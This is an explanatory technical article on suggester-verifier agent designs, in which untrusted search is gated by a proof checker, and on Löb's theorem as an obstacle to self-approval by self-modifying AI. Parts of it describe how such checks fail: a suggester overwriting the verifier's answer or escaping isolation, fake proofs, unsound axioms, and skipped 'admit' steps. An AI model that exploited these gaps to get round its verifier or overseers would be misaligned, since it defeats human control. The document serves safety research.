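# Suggester-verifier agents: untrusted search with a proof-checking core

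## What is a suggester-verifier agent?

A suggester-verifier agent is an artificial agent that splits every decision between two programs. The suggester searches for a good action and for a formal proof that the action is acceptable. There is no limit on how large or opaque the suggester can be. The verifier is a small program that only checks the proof. The agent carries out the proposed action if the verifier receives a valid proof, and otherwise takes a default action that its designers chose in advance. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed the design in the 2010s as a mathematical model of an AI system that rewrites its own code.

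The design relies on answers being easier to check than to find. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8051 could try dividing it by each prime in order, and would fail twenty-two times before reaching 83. Checking the answer "83 and 97" takes a single multiplication, which is just as conclusive if the answer came from a dishonest source or a program that nobody understands. The exact wording of the request still matters, because the trivial answer "1 and 8051" also passes the check unless the request rules out 1.

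The search program is untrusted mostly because strong search finds things its users did not expect. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate designs, to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm found a design that used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The physical hardware allowed more possibilities than the experimenters had in mind, so this happened without any malice. Requiring a proof would probably have blocked the design, because it relied on the nearby computers. An ordinary written model of the circuit would leave them out, so nobody could have proved from the model that the circuit would oscillate.

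### One decision, followed through

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, call the search program the suggester and the checking program the verifier. In their version the suggester has to prove that its command is no worse than the default. The rule that fixes the default action for each observation is the fallback policy. Their procedure for one decision takes three lines, which in words come to this:

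1. Run the suggester on the current observation and the default action, and collect a command and a proof.
2. If the verifier accepts the proof for that observation, default and command, output the command.
3. Otherwise output the default.

Suppose the agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre tank. The open valve lets in 2 litres a second. The score for a decision is the number of litres in the tank afterwards, or zero if the tank overflows. The fallback policy is to leave the valve shut. The gauge reads 40 litres.

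The suggester proposes opening the valve for ten seconds and supplies a proof. Ten seconds at 2 litres a second adds 20 litres, and 40 plus 20 is 60. Since 60 is below 100, nothing overflows and the score is 60. The default scores 40, and 60 is at least 40. The verifier checks each line of the proof and finds them all correct, so the valve opens.

Now suppose the suggester proposes forty seconds. That adds 80 litres, the tank overflows and the score is zero, so the suggester would have to prove that 0 is at least 40. It might send a fake proof containing the line "40 + 80 = 90". The verifier rejects that line, whether it came from a bug or a deliberate attempt to cause a flood, and the valve stays shut.

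The suggester must prove a statement called the target theorem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) takes this term from earlier work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In the paper's model, the target theorem is that the proposed action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback action, where expected utility is the average score over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The suggester may also return an error value instead of a proposal, which the agent treats the same way as a bad proof.

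An inequality of this kind only sets a minimum. Opening the valve for one second passes, since 42 is at least 40, although thirty seconds would have filled the tank. The verifier does not rank proposals or look for better ones, so how much the agent improves on its default depends on the suggester.

Fallenstein and Soares connect this division to a phrase of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted an artificial general intelligence that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". They credit the fallback policy with the second half of the phrase. People may be unable to write down a fallback that solves the world's most pressing problems, but they can write "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. The suggester is meant to provide the first half. The designers pick one that they have reason to hope will improve on the default, without fully trusting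 it. This account gives the fallback policy a little too much credit, because a harmless default protects nobody if the suggester's proposals go through unchecked. The proof requirement is needed to ensure that the actions that replace the default keep its merits.

### Theories and proofs

The arithmetic in the tank example was informal, but a program can only check a proof written in a formal theory. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms (statements accepted at the start) and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The axioms and rules are both patterns of symbols. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and the last line is the theorem.

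A very small theory will do as an illustration. Its symbols are 0, +, = and S, where S means "the number after", so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. It has two axioms:

- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)

The rules allow filling in the letters x and y with any number expression, and replacing one side of an equation by the other. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the second axiom with S0 for x and 0 for y.
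2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the first axiom with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from line 1, after replacing S0 + 0 by S0 as line 2 permits.

A program can check this list by comparing strings of characters, without any understanding of numbers or addition. The same holds for theories that cover nearly all of mathematics, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which Fallenstein and Soares use as their example. Proofs in such theories can be enormously long, but each step is still matched against a short list of patterns, so the checker can stay small. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes a theorem prover whose logical core is about 400 lines of code.

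A statement is provable in a theory if a proof of it exists. Checking a given proof is routine, but if the theory is consistent and covers ordinary arithmetic, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. So a suggester's failure to find a proof doesn't show that its idea was bad. The proof may have been too long to find, or the axioms too weak to prove the statement. The agent falls back in either case.

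It also matters whether the theory itself deserves belief. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so an inconsistent theory proves every target theorem, including the one for holding the valve open for forty seconds. Even a verifier that worked perfectly would then block nothing that came with a well-formed proof.

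Soundness, a stronger property than consistency, means that everything the theory proves is true. Suppose one of the tank agent's axioms gives the capacity as 200 litres, when the real tank holds 100. The theory can still be consistent, but it now proves that opening the valve for forty seconds leaves 120 litres in the tank with no overflow. The verifier accepts the proof, and the real tank overflows. Someone who relies on a suggester-verifier agent is therefore relying on the theory being sound, not just consistent.

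### Approving a successor without predicting it

This is overkill for a water tank, since the designers could work out the good settings themselves. MIRI's researchers had a harder decision in mind, in which the proposal is a new version of the agent.

In Fallenstein and Soares's model, a proposal to change the agent's code is treated like any other. Each action specifies both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's next internal state, so leaving the code alone is also a choice of successor. Either way, the agent needs grounds for thinking that the next version will act well.

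It cannot get those grounds by listing the next version's actions. If an agent could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares (*Vingean Reflection*, 2015) call this the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Reasoning about other agents under this limit is called Vingean reflection. In their research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein describe the subject as the study of reliable methods for reasoning about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

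People already rely on reasoning whose results they cannot predict. The Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, or they could have played at its level themselves. But they knew how it searched the tree of possible continuations, and concluded from this that it would try to win and do so effectively. The page adds that the problem arises even without a successor. A chess player who decides to think for another minute does not know what the thoughts will be, only that they will probably help.

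The suggester-verifier design makes this kind of abstract confidence precise. An agent considering whether to build a successor with the same architecture can read the successor's code and see that it will only take its fallback action or an action with a valid proof. The agent doesn't need to know which action the successor will pick, or understand the successor's suggester, which could be far better than its own. It only needs to check the verifier, which decides which actions are allowed, and compare the successor's fallback policy with its own.

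The agent still has to infer "the action will be good" from "the successor will have a proof that its action is good". People who believe the theory is sound make this inference without noticing. An agent that reasons inside the same theory as its successor cannot make it in general, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Much of the research on these agents has gone into working around this obstacle.

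The abstract in MIRI's *New report*, which announced the 2015 paper, concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. It holds that the usual alternative, an agent that maximises expected utility, fails to reflect the Vingean principle. The 2014 paper adds that logic suits source code much better than it suits the physical world, and that a self-improving system would probably use some form of logic whenever it needed very high confidence in a property of its next version's code. That argument seems right, but it supports proofs about what a program will do much more clearly than proofs about the program's effects on the world.

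### Where the idea came from

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will be useful. The program's axioms describe the hardware, the initial code and the utility function that defines "useful". Fallenstein and Soares note that the suggester-verifier agent is closely related to this design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what such a program could prove about a copy of itself. An early draft of their paper appeared in 2013 with the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, after Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and others had helped refine the work at two MIRI workshops. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The most straightforward formalism ran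 into the difficulty with Löb's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares set out the suggester-verifier architecture as a setting for studying that obstacle. Their 2015 report reviewed the proof-based work under the heading of Vingean reflection.

The next step was to try building one, and Ramana Kumar received a $36,750 grant to do so. The grant summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, gives the minimum requirement that an agent should be able to trust that its modified self will take only safe actions. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) programmed a restricted way of passing from "provable" to "true" in an existing theorem prover, but this required a strong extra assumption about infinite sets. The agent was meant to run in Botworld, a simulated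 grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. They judged the full self-improving agent possible but harder than they had expected. Kumar estimated that it would take four person-years of work, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the underlying tools.

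Later work has gone in two directions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) still study tiling but no longer require proofs, and they sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin of Harvard University argues that programs able to inspect and modify themselves are worth reconsidering now that formal verification and large language models have improved, provided that each modification comes with a proof.

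## What does the proof check guarantee, and what must still be trusted?

The proof check guarantees only that a suggester-verifier agent never does worse than its fallback policy, by the agent's own definition of expected utility. The argument takes a few lines and assumes nothing about the suggester's honesty or skill. But the guarantee depends on the other parts of the agent, and it matters in practice only if that definition of expected utility fits the world.

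### The 2014 model

Fallenstein and Soares model a single decision, in which the agent makes one observation o from a finite set O and takes one action a from a finite set A. They call this view "myopic". Later consequences, including what later versions of the agent do, still count, but only as part of the value of the present action.

That value is EU(o, a), the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The definition of the function EU contains nearly everything the agent knows about its environment. But the agent never computes EU(o, a) for any particular action. It only has the definition, written in the language of set theory, which can describe quantities that no computer could calculate.

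A definition is enough because comparing two numbers can be far easier than calculating them. We know that 7^1000 + 1 is larger than 7^1000 without writing out the 846 digits of either. Likewise, if two delivery routes differ only in how much fuel they burn, a proof can show that the one that burns less is at least as good, even if the exact value of either route depends on next year's economy.

The fallback policy and the suggester, on the other hand, have to be programs that run. The suggester's proof has to be in some fixed theory T, such as ZFC. With fallback(o) standing for the default action, the target theorem reads:

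EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

The agent then follows this rule:

```
agent(o):
    default = fallback(o)
    result = suggester(o)
    if result is an error:
        return default
    (a, proof) = result
    goal = the sentence "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default)"
    if proof is a valid proof of goal in T:
        return a
    return default
```

The agent writes the goal sentence itself. If the suggester could choose the sentence, a valid proof that 1 + 1 = 2 would be enough to get any action approved. The sentence also names one specific action, so a proof about that action can't be used to approve another.

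In the model, the suggester always returns something. A real search may run forever, so a working agent needs a time limit and must treat a timeout as an error. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes proofs for the theorem prover Coq. The software around the agent stops any proof step that runs too long and limits the number of retries.

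### Why the agent never does worse than its fallback

The claim is that EU(o, agent(o)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)) for every observation o. There are two cases, one for each thing the agent can return.

1. The agent returns the default. Then the two sides of the inequality are the same number, and the inequality holds.
2. The agent returns the suggester's action a. It only does this after the check succeeds, so if the checker works, T proves "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default)". If T is also sound, EU(o, a) really is at least EU(o, default).

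The argument uses soundness only in case 2, to go from "T proves it" to "it is true". Fallenstein and Soares argue, in ordinary mathematical prose from outside T, that anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true should believe that the architecture does at least as well as the fallback.

Neither case depends on how the suggester found its proposal, so the inequality holds whether the suggester is highly capable, random or hostile.

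Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, calls such an agent a "meliorizing" suggester-verifier, meaning that it tries to improve on a default. He writes that the proposal must have more expected utility than the default, but his formula, like the one above, requires only at least as much. Under the formula, an action exactly as good as the default passes, so the agent may switch to it for no gain.

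### An example with four actions

Suppose the agent has four actions for some observation. The fallback policy picks "hold", which is worth 0.40. Action A is worth 0.55, B is worth 0.90 and C is worth 0.20. These numbers follow from the definition of EU, though the agent never computes them. What the agent does depends on what the suggester returns:

| The suggester returns | EU of the action it worked on | The agent does | EU of what the agent does |
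|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a short valid proof | 0.55 | A | 0.55 |
| an error, after running out of time on B | 0.90 | hold | 0.40 |
| C, with an invalid proof | 0.20 | hold | 0.40 |

With A, the agent gains 0.15 over its default. With C, the check prevents a loss of 0.20. With B, the agent misses an available gain of 0.50, and it would have done better if the suggester had spent the time on A.

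The agent reacts to B and C in the same way. If T is sound, no valid proof for C can exist, because 0.20 is less than 0.40, but a proof for B may well exist and just be hard to find. A better suggester would find more such proofs, but Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that any search program with a computable rule for giving up will give up on infinitely many provable statements, however well it is trained.

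Now suppose that the definition of EU is wrong about A, and A is really worth 0.10. The proof is still valid, so the agent does A and gets 0.10 when holding would have brought 0.40. T proved a true statement about the function EU, and the checker checked the proof correctly, but the function doesn't describe the world accurately.

A definition could quite easily go wrong like this. Suppose A is worth 0.60 if it works and 0.10 if it fails, and the definition puts the chance of success at 90%. Then EU gives A a value of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.55, but if A always fails, its real value is 0.10. Smaller errors can leave the comparison correct, since A is at least as good as holding whenever its real chance of success is 60% or more. A definition that overrates every action by the same amount does no harm.

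EU can be wrong about how the world behaves, for instance about the chance of success. It can also be wrong about what people want, for instance if it scores a tank by the litres of water in it when the owner cares whether the water is clean. Kang and Kim make nearly the same distinction for safety proofs about software. The formal definition of "safe" may not capture what people mean by the word, and the model of the program may leave out something the deployed system can do.

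Even with a perfect definition, the guarantee covers only the average outcome. One time in ten, A fails and leaves the agent with 0.10, which is worse than holding. An action with a small chance of disaster can also pass if its other gains are large enough, which is hard to reconcile with the hope for an agent that is almost certainly not destructive. A different target theorem would be stricter. Kumar and Fallenstein suggest that for an agent in Botworld, "safe" could mean that a particular robot is not destroyed.

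### What the guarantee rests on

For a real agent to do at least as well as its fallback, six things have to be right. They form its trusted base, the set of everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold:

- The theory T is sound.
- The checker accepts only valid proofs in T, and the hardware runs it correctly.
- The definition of EU describes what actions are really worth.
- The fallback policy is a program that runs and returns an action.
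- The agent carries out exactly the action that the proof names.
- The suggester affects the world only through what it returns.

Whether a false claim about the world makes the theory unsound depends on whether the claim is an axiom or part of a definition. The tank agent's wrong capacity was in an axiom, so its theory was unsound. In the 2014 model, T can be pure set theory, and a wrong capacity would go into the definition of EU, so T would still prove only true statements, though about a badly chosen function.

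For some statements, the argument needs only the consistency of T, not its soundness. Kang and Kim consider statements of the form "no input ever makes this program do the forbidden thing", which logicians call Π₁ statements. If such a statement is false, some particular input makes the program do it, and T can prove this because a proof can record the program's run on that input step by step. A consistent T therefore cannot also prove the original statement. The same reasoning works when EU is a function whose values a program could calculate exactly as fractions.

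A consistent theory can still prove false claims about goals of the "sooner or later" kind. Take ZFC and add the axiom "ZFC contains a contradiction". If ZFC is consistent, so is the new theory, but the added axiom is false. Now consider an action that starts a search through all ZFC proofs and opens a valve if it finds a contradiction, with a utility of 1 if the valve ever opens. The new theory proves that this action is worth 1, but the search never ends and the valve stays shut. Nobody would choose this theory on purpose, but an agent that used it would wait forever for the valve to open.

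A proof check can be trusted only if the logic is sound and the checker implements it correctly. Harrison set out to verify both for his theorem prover. In 2026 the developers of Lean, another theorem prover, fixed several bugs in its kernel, the small part that makes the final check of every proof. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, give evidence for the soundness of one prover down to the machine code that runs it. The hardware must still be trusted, since a memory fault could turn "reject" into "accept".

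The trusted base also includes the code around the kernel, such as the ban on skipped steps. Coq lets a user write "admit" to skip a step until later, so a file can look finished while part of the proof is missing. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, the Coq kernel checks whether a proof is correct, but the surrounding software has to ban "admit" separately.

The agent must be able to run the fallback, because that is what it does when the proof fails. This rules out "take the action with the highest EU", which would be an excellent fallback and is easy to define, but which nobody can compute in general. The fallback also has to stay available while the suggester works. In the model, the search takes no time, but if holding loses value during a real search, the 0.40 in the target theorem is out of date. Finally, the guarantee is relative to the fallback, so a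 poor fallback makes it nearly worthless. For example, if holding were worth 0.05, C could pass with a valid proof.

A proof about one action does not apply to another. If someone has crossed two wires, so that the command for A sets off C, the agent gets 0.20 even though its proof is valid. Soares makes this dependence on execution explicit. He places the agent in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and writes the target theorem with the expression do(A := a), where A now stands for the agent's choice and the expression means that this choice is set to a. The theorem is therefore about what follows if the agent actually does a.

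Failures after that point are easier to handle, because EU can include them. Soares's example is an agent that tries to install a successor, where cosmic rays, unexpected faults or other agents might spoil the attempt. He first requires a proof that the installation is certain to work. He then relaxes this requirement by weighting the values of success and failure by their probabilities, as in the sum that gave 0.55 for A.

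The assumption that the suggester is isolated is easy to miss because it holds automatically in the model, where the suggester is a mathematical function that can only return a value. On a real computer, the suggester is a running program that draws power, writes to memory and may be able to reach a network. It could do damage before the verifier starts, or overwrite the verifier's answer. Kumar and Fallenstein put the suggester's code in the same program as the verifier, because a verified way of running separate code on the fly was still a research problem. That program or its language must then keep the suggester's code from interfering with the check.

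A barrier around the suggester helps only if it covers every way out. Kang and Kim note that a monitor blocks only what passes through it, and that if there are too many possible routes to list, the claim that all of them are covered needs its own proof. Fallenstein and Soares allow for problems at the boundary between agent and environment in the next decision, but not in the present one. Their model of the next decision includes a probability that the agent's behaviour will no longer consist of making an observation and carrying out the chosen action.

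### Trusting the verifier instead of the whole agent

The two-case argument does not depend on how the suggester works. It applies unchanged if the agent replaces its suggester with one a thousand times larger, provided the new one is equally well isolated. In this sense, to trust itself, the agent needs to trust only a small program that rarely changes.

Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. It requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and it checks that the new version keeps the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker. The system's builders must establish that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true, but they need to do this only once, however many updates follow.

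Amin states the idea in its strongest form, saying that language models can propose modifications together with proofs, "while only the mechanical kernel remains trusted". This is a fair description of what must be trusted to judge a proof, but it leaves out the specification, which is the formal statement of what counts as acceptable together with the model of the world it refers to. In the 2014 model, the specification consists of the target theorem and the definition of EU. The example with the overrated action A shows that an error in the specification does as much damage as a broken checker.

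Amin's framework lists the policy, which is the criterion a modification must meet, separately from the gate that enforces it. In her main example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the policy is that a modification may add new behaviour but must leave existing behaviour unchanged. One proposal makes a number at the front of a list multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. It passes because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result, and the kernel rejects it because no proof exists that it preserves the old behaviour. Both verdicts are correct under the policy, but if the users had wanted doubled results, the kernel would have rejected a change they needed.

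Someone still has to write down what the agent should prove. In 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein called proofs about AI systems premature because the specifications were still unclear. They made an exception for how a system can reason about its own successors, where they thought formal methods could already help.

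## Why can the agent not simply approve a successor built like itself?

Suppose a suggester-verifier agent considers replacing itself with a version that has a better suggester and is otherwise the same. To approve the change, it would have to turn the two-case argument for its own design into a formal proof in T. One step of that argument relies on T being sound, but a consistent theory that covers ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, and the agent cannot overcome it with a better suggester or more time.

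### What the agent has to prove

Fallenstein and Soares break the problem into steps. The agent has observed o and is considering an action a that installs a successor. The successor will make its own observation o′ and then take an action, written successor(o′). The value of the rewrite is an average over the possible next observations and the possibility of a breakdown, in which the successor cannot observe and act normally:

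EU(o, a) = P(break) × EU′(break) + Σ P(o′) × EU′(o′, successor(o′))

Here Σ adds up the terms for all possible next observations, and EU′ is the expected utility function for the next decision.

Suppose the agent's current default is worth 0.40. After the rewrite, the successor's gauge will read "high" with probability 0.6 and "low" with probability 0.3. There is also a 0.1 probability of a breakdown, which is worth 0.10. The successor's default is worth 0.50 after a high reading and 0.40 after a low one. If the successor always took its default, the rewrite would be worth 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.43.

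The agent first has to prove that this number is at least 0.40. In general, installing the successor and then following the new fallback policy must be at least as good as taking the old default now. This condition involves neither suggester, so its proof only has to deal with simple programs. The condition would fail, however, if the new default were worth only 0.40 after a high reading. The number would then be 0.37, and this argument could not justify the rewrite however good the new suggester was.

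But the successor won't always take its default. If it responded to a high reading with an action worth 0.20, the rewrite would be worth only 0.25. The agent therefore also needs a lemma (an intermediate result) that covers every possible next observation:

EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, newfallback(o′))

With the lemma, the value after each reading is at least what the new default would have given. The rewrite is then worth at least 0.43, which is more than 0.40, so the target theorem follows.

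To prove the lemma, the agent can read the successor's code and go through the same two cases. If the successor takes its default, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise its verifier has accepted a proof in the successor's theory, T′. The agent then knows that T′ proves the inequality, but it needs to know that the inequality is true.

Axioms of the following kind would close the gap, one for each formula φ about a number n:

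For every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Together they form a reflection schema. Since there are finitely many observations and actions, the agent can code each pair as a number and let φ be the inequality in the lemma. The lemma then follows, and the agent can approve the rewrite.

The agent needs the schema only for proofs that nobody has found yet. If it already has a proof, it can repeat the proof line by line and reach the conclusion itself. In this finite model it could even run the new suggester on every possible observation and check each result, but then it would have predicted everything the successor will do, which the Vingean principle rules out for a successor smarter than the agent.

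### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

A successor built like the agent would keep the agent's theory, so that T′ = T. T would then have to contain its own reflection schema. Logicians can write down a theory that does, but any such theory is inconsistent.

To see this, let φ be "0 = 1". The schema then includes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, it proves that T does not prove 0 = 1, and so it proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for every consistent theory that covers ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. So T is inconsistent, and a verifier that uses it cannot block anything.

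An obvious repair is to keep the schema only for the one formula the agent needs. This fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few lines. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Let U be T with the extra axiom "φ is false".

1. U proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true.
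2. If U were inconsistent, T would prove φ, by an ordinary proof by contradiction. So U can conclude from line 1 that U is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So U is inconsistent.
4. Therefore T proves φ.

For the agent, φ is the inequality between an arbitrary action and the successor's default. If T had the reflection schema for just this formula, T would prove that every action is at least as good as the default. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would make the default the worst of all possible policies. If the successor faced the earlier choice among four actions, T would prove that C, worth 0.20, is at least as good as holding, worth 0.40, and the verifier would have to accept the proof.

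The difficulty extends beyond arithmetic to logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three common assumptions about belief, once the logic allows sentences that refer to themselves: an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of the logic. Several standard logics become inconsistent as a result, and the paper proposes weaker ones that avoid this.

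### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate the problem with an example that uses no logical notation. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, which is its default, or wait and face the same choice again.

An agent that accepts the conclusions of its own future proofs can reason as follows: "If I wait, then next time I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is just as good. In both cases the button ends up pressed. So waiting is as good as pressing now." The agent then waits, reasons the same way at each later step, and never presses the button.

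This is the procrastination paradox. It only requires the agent to trust its own later reasoning enough, so the problem may not be specific to formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has almost the same problem.

An agent that uses plain ZFC has no reflection schema, so it cannot carry out the argument for waiting and takes its default action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. But ZFC gives the right result here only because the default happens to be the right action. The agent would reject a harmless upgrade for the same reason that it presses the button.

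The paradox also needs an endless chain of decisions. A comment on the Alignment Forum page *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares it to a recursion without a base case. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent will have no successor to pass the job to and will press the button. A deadline removes this argument for waiting, but a theory that contains its own reflection schema is still inconsistent.

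### Changing the theory at every rewrite

The agent and its successor cannot share a theory in this argument, but one remedy is to give the successor a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection schema for T₀, and so on. These theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with one further axiom about very large infinite sets. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Starting from a higher number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many, and each successor can prove less than the agent that built it.

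Suppose instead that each theory proves the full soundness of the next, in a series that goes on forever. If the theories extend Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, then none of them is sound. This follows from a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong, which Yudkowsky (2013) reports in *The Procrastination Paradox*. The theorem shows that all the theories in such a series have only nonstandard models, which means their axioms can hold only in structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each theory therefore has at least one axiom that is false of the ordinary whole numbers.

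An endless series becomes possible if each theory has the reflection schema for the next one only for certain statements. Fallenstein and Soares describe such a series of sound theories, which Fallenstein found in 2013. The permitted statements have the form "for every number t, P(t) holds", where a program can check each case. One example they give is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". "Someone presses the button sooner or later" does not have this form, so the agent cannot use the schema to argue for waiting.

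To use this series, the agent needs a target theorem of the permitted form. Fallenstein and Soares get one by splitting the utility into amounts received at separate time steps, with later steps counting for less. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step can add at most 1/1024 to the total. If an action is worse than the default, a calculation over enough steps will show it, because even the maximum utility at every remaining step could not make up the difference. The claim that the action is at least as good therefore amounts to the claim that no such calculation will ever show a shortfall, which has the permitted form.

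This allows unlimited rewrites, but a program must be able to calculate the utility at each step, whereas the original model needed only a definition of expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares also leave out the details of the proof for lack of space.

### When the order of search matters

Agents that share a theory can sometimes rely on one another, and Löb's theorem can even help them do so. In one example, each agent in an endless chain can continue, quit or explode. Continuing is best as long as no later agent explodes, and quitting gives a smaller but safe payoff. Each agent searches for proofs in PA in a fixed order and takes the first action it can prove good enough.

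Suppose the next agent first searches for a proof that exploding is good enough. No such proof exists if PA is consistent, but if PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed and the next agent would explode. To rule this out, the present agent would have to prove that PA is consistent, which it cannot do in PA. It therefore cannot prove that continuing is good enough. Instead, it finds a proof that quitting is good enough and quits, even though the next agent would not have exploded.

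Suppose that every agent begins by looking for a proof that continuing is good enough, and that PA can prove they all search in this order. If PA proves "every agent continues", then PA also proves that continuing is good enough for each agent, so each agent's first search succeeds and every agent continues. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that every agent continues, then every agent continues". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every agent continues, so every agent does continue.

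The success is fragile, because searching for a different action too early, even once, can prevent it. A designer who wants to be free to choose any suggester can hardly rely on every agent in the chain searching in the right order.

Real programs also have to stop searching for a proof at some point, but a version of Löb's theorem covers bounded searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this version to a program that cooperates if it can find a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself and the limit on proof length is large enough, both copies find such a proof and cooperate. So limiting proof length does not by itself avoid Löbian reasoning.

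### Artemov's proof of consistency

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), the logician Sergei Artemov disputes the usual view that Gödel's theorem prevents PA from proving its own consistency. He describes a procedure that takes any formal derivation in PA and produces a PA proof that the derivation does not contain a contradiction. He then proves in PA that the procedure always works. It works because every derivation uses only finitely many axioms, and PA can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms.

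Artemov argues that this is what the mathematician David Hilbert originally meant by a consistency proof. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) claims that the result removes "perceived logical barriers" to self-verifying AI.

Artemov's result does not help the agent approve its successor. He agrees that the single sentence "no derivation contains a contradiction" remains unprovable in PA, and he shows that his proofs, which he calls selector proofs, add no new theorems to PA. The agent's lemma is a single sentence about every proof the successor might find, but Artemov's procedure deals with one derivation at a time, after someone has supplied it. An ordinary verifier can already check a derivation at that point.

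Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, had described the same gap for artificial agents. Any number g either encodes a proof of 0 = 1 or does not. If it does not, a finite calculation confirms this. If it does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including that g is not such a proof. So the theory can prove "for every g, it is provable that g is not a proof of 0 = 1", but it cannot prove "for every g, g is not a proof of 0 = 1".

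An agent could gain from this only if its designers let it act on the weaker statement. They would allow that because they themselves believe the theory is sound, which the agent still could not prove.

### A successor that thinks but does not act

Weaver proposes to change what the agent may act on. In one of his examples, a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence A, which the machine needs before it may take some action. The machine knows that A is provable but cannot conclude that A is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The designers could avoid this by letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A.

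That rule does not cover every case, so Weaver adds the notion of an "assertible" sentence, one that has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and the agent may act on any sentence it has proved assertible. The system has no general rule that assertible sentences are true, since such a rule would bring the contradiction back. Weaver proves that if the underlying theory is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that such a statement is assertible.

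Delegating actions is harder, because the first agent must approve all the second agent's future judgements at once. Weaver suggests avoiding this by "allowing the second agent only to think, not to act". He says that for a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

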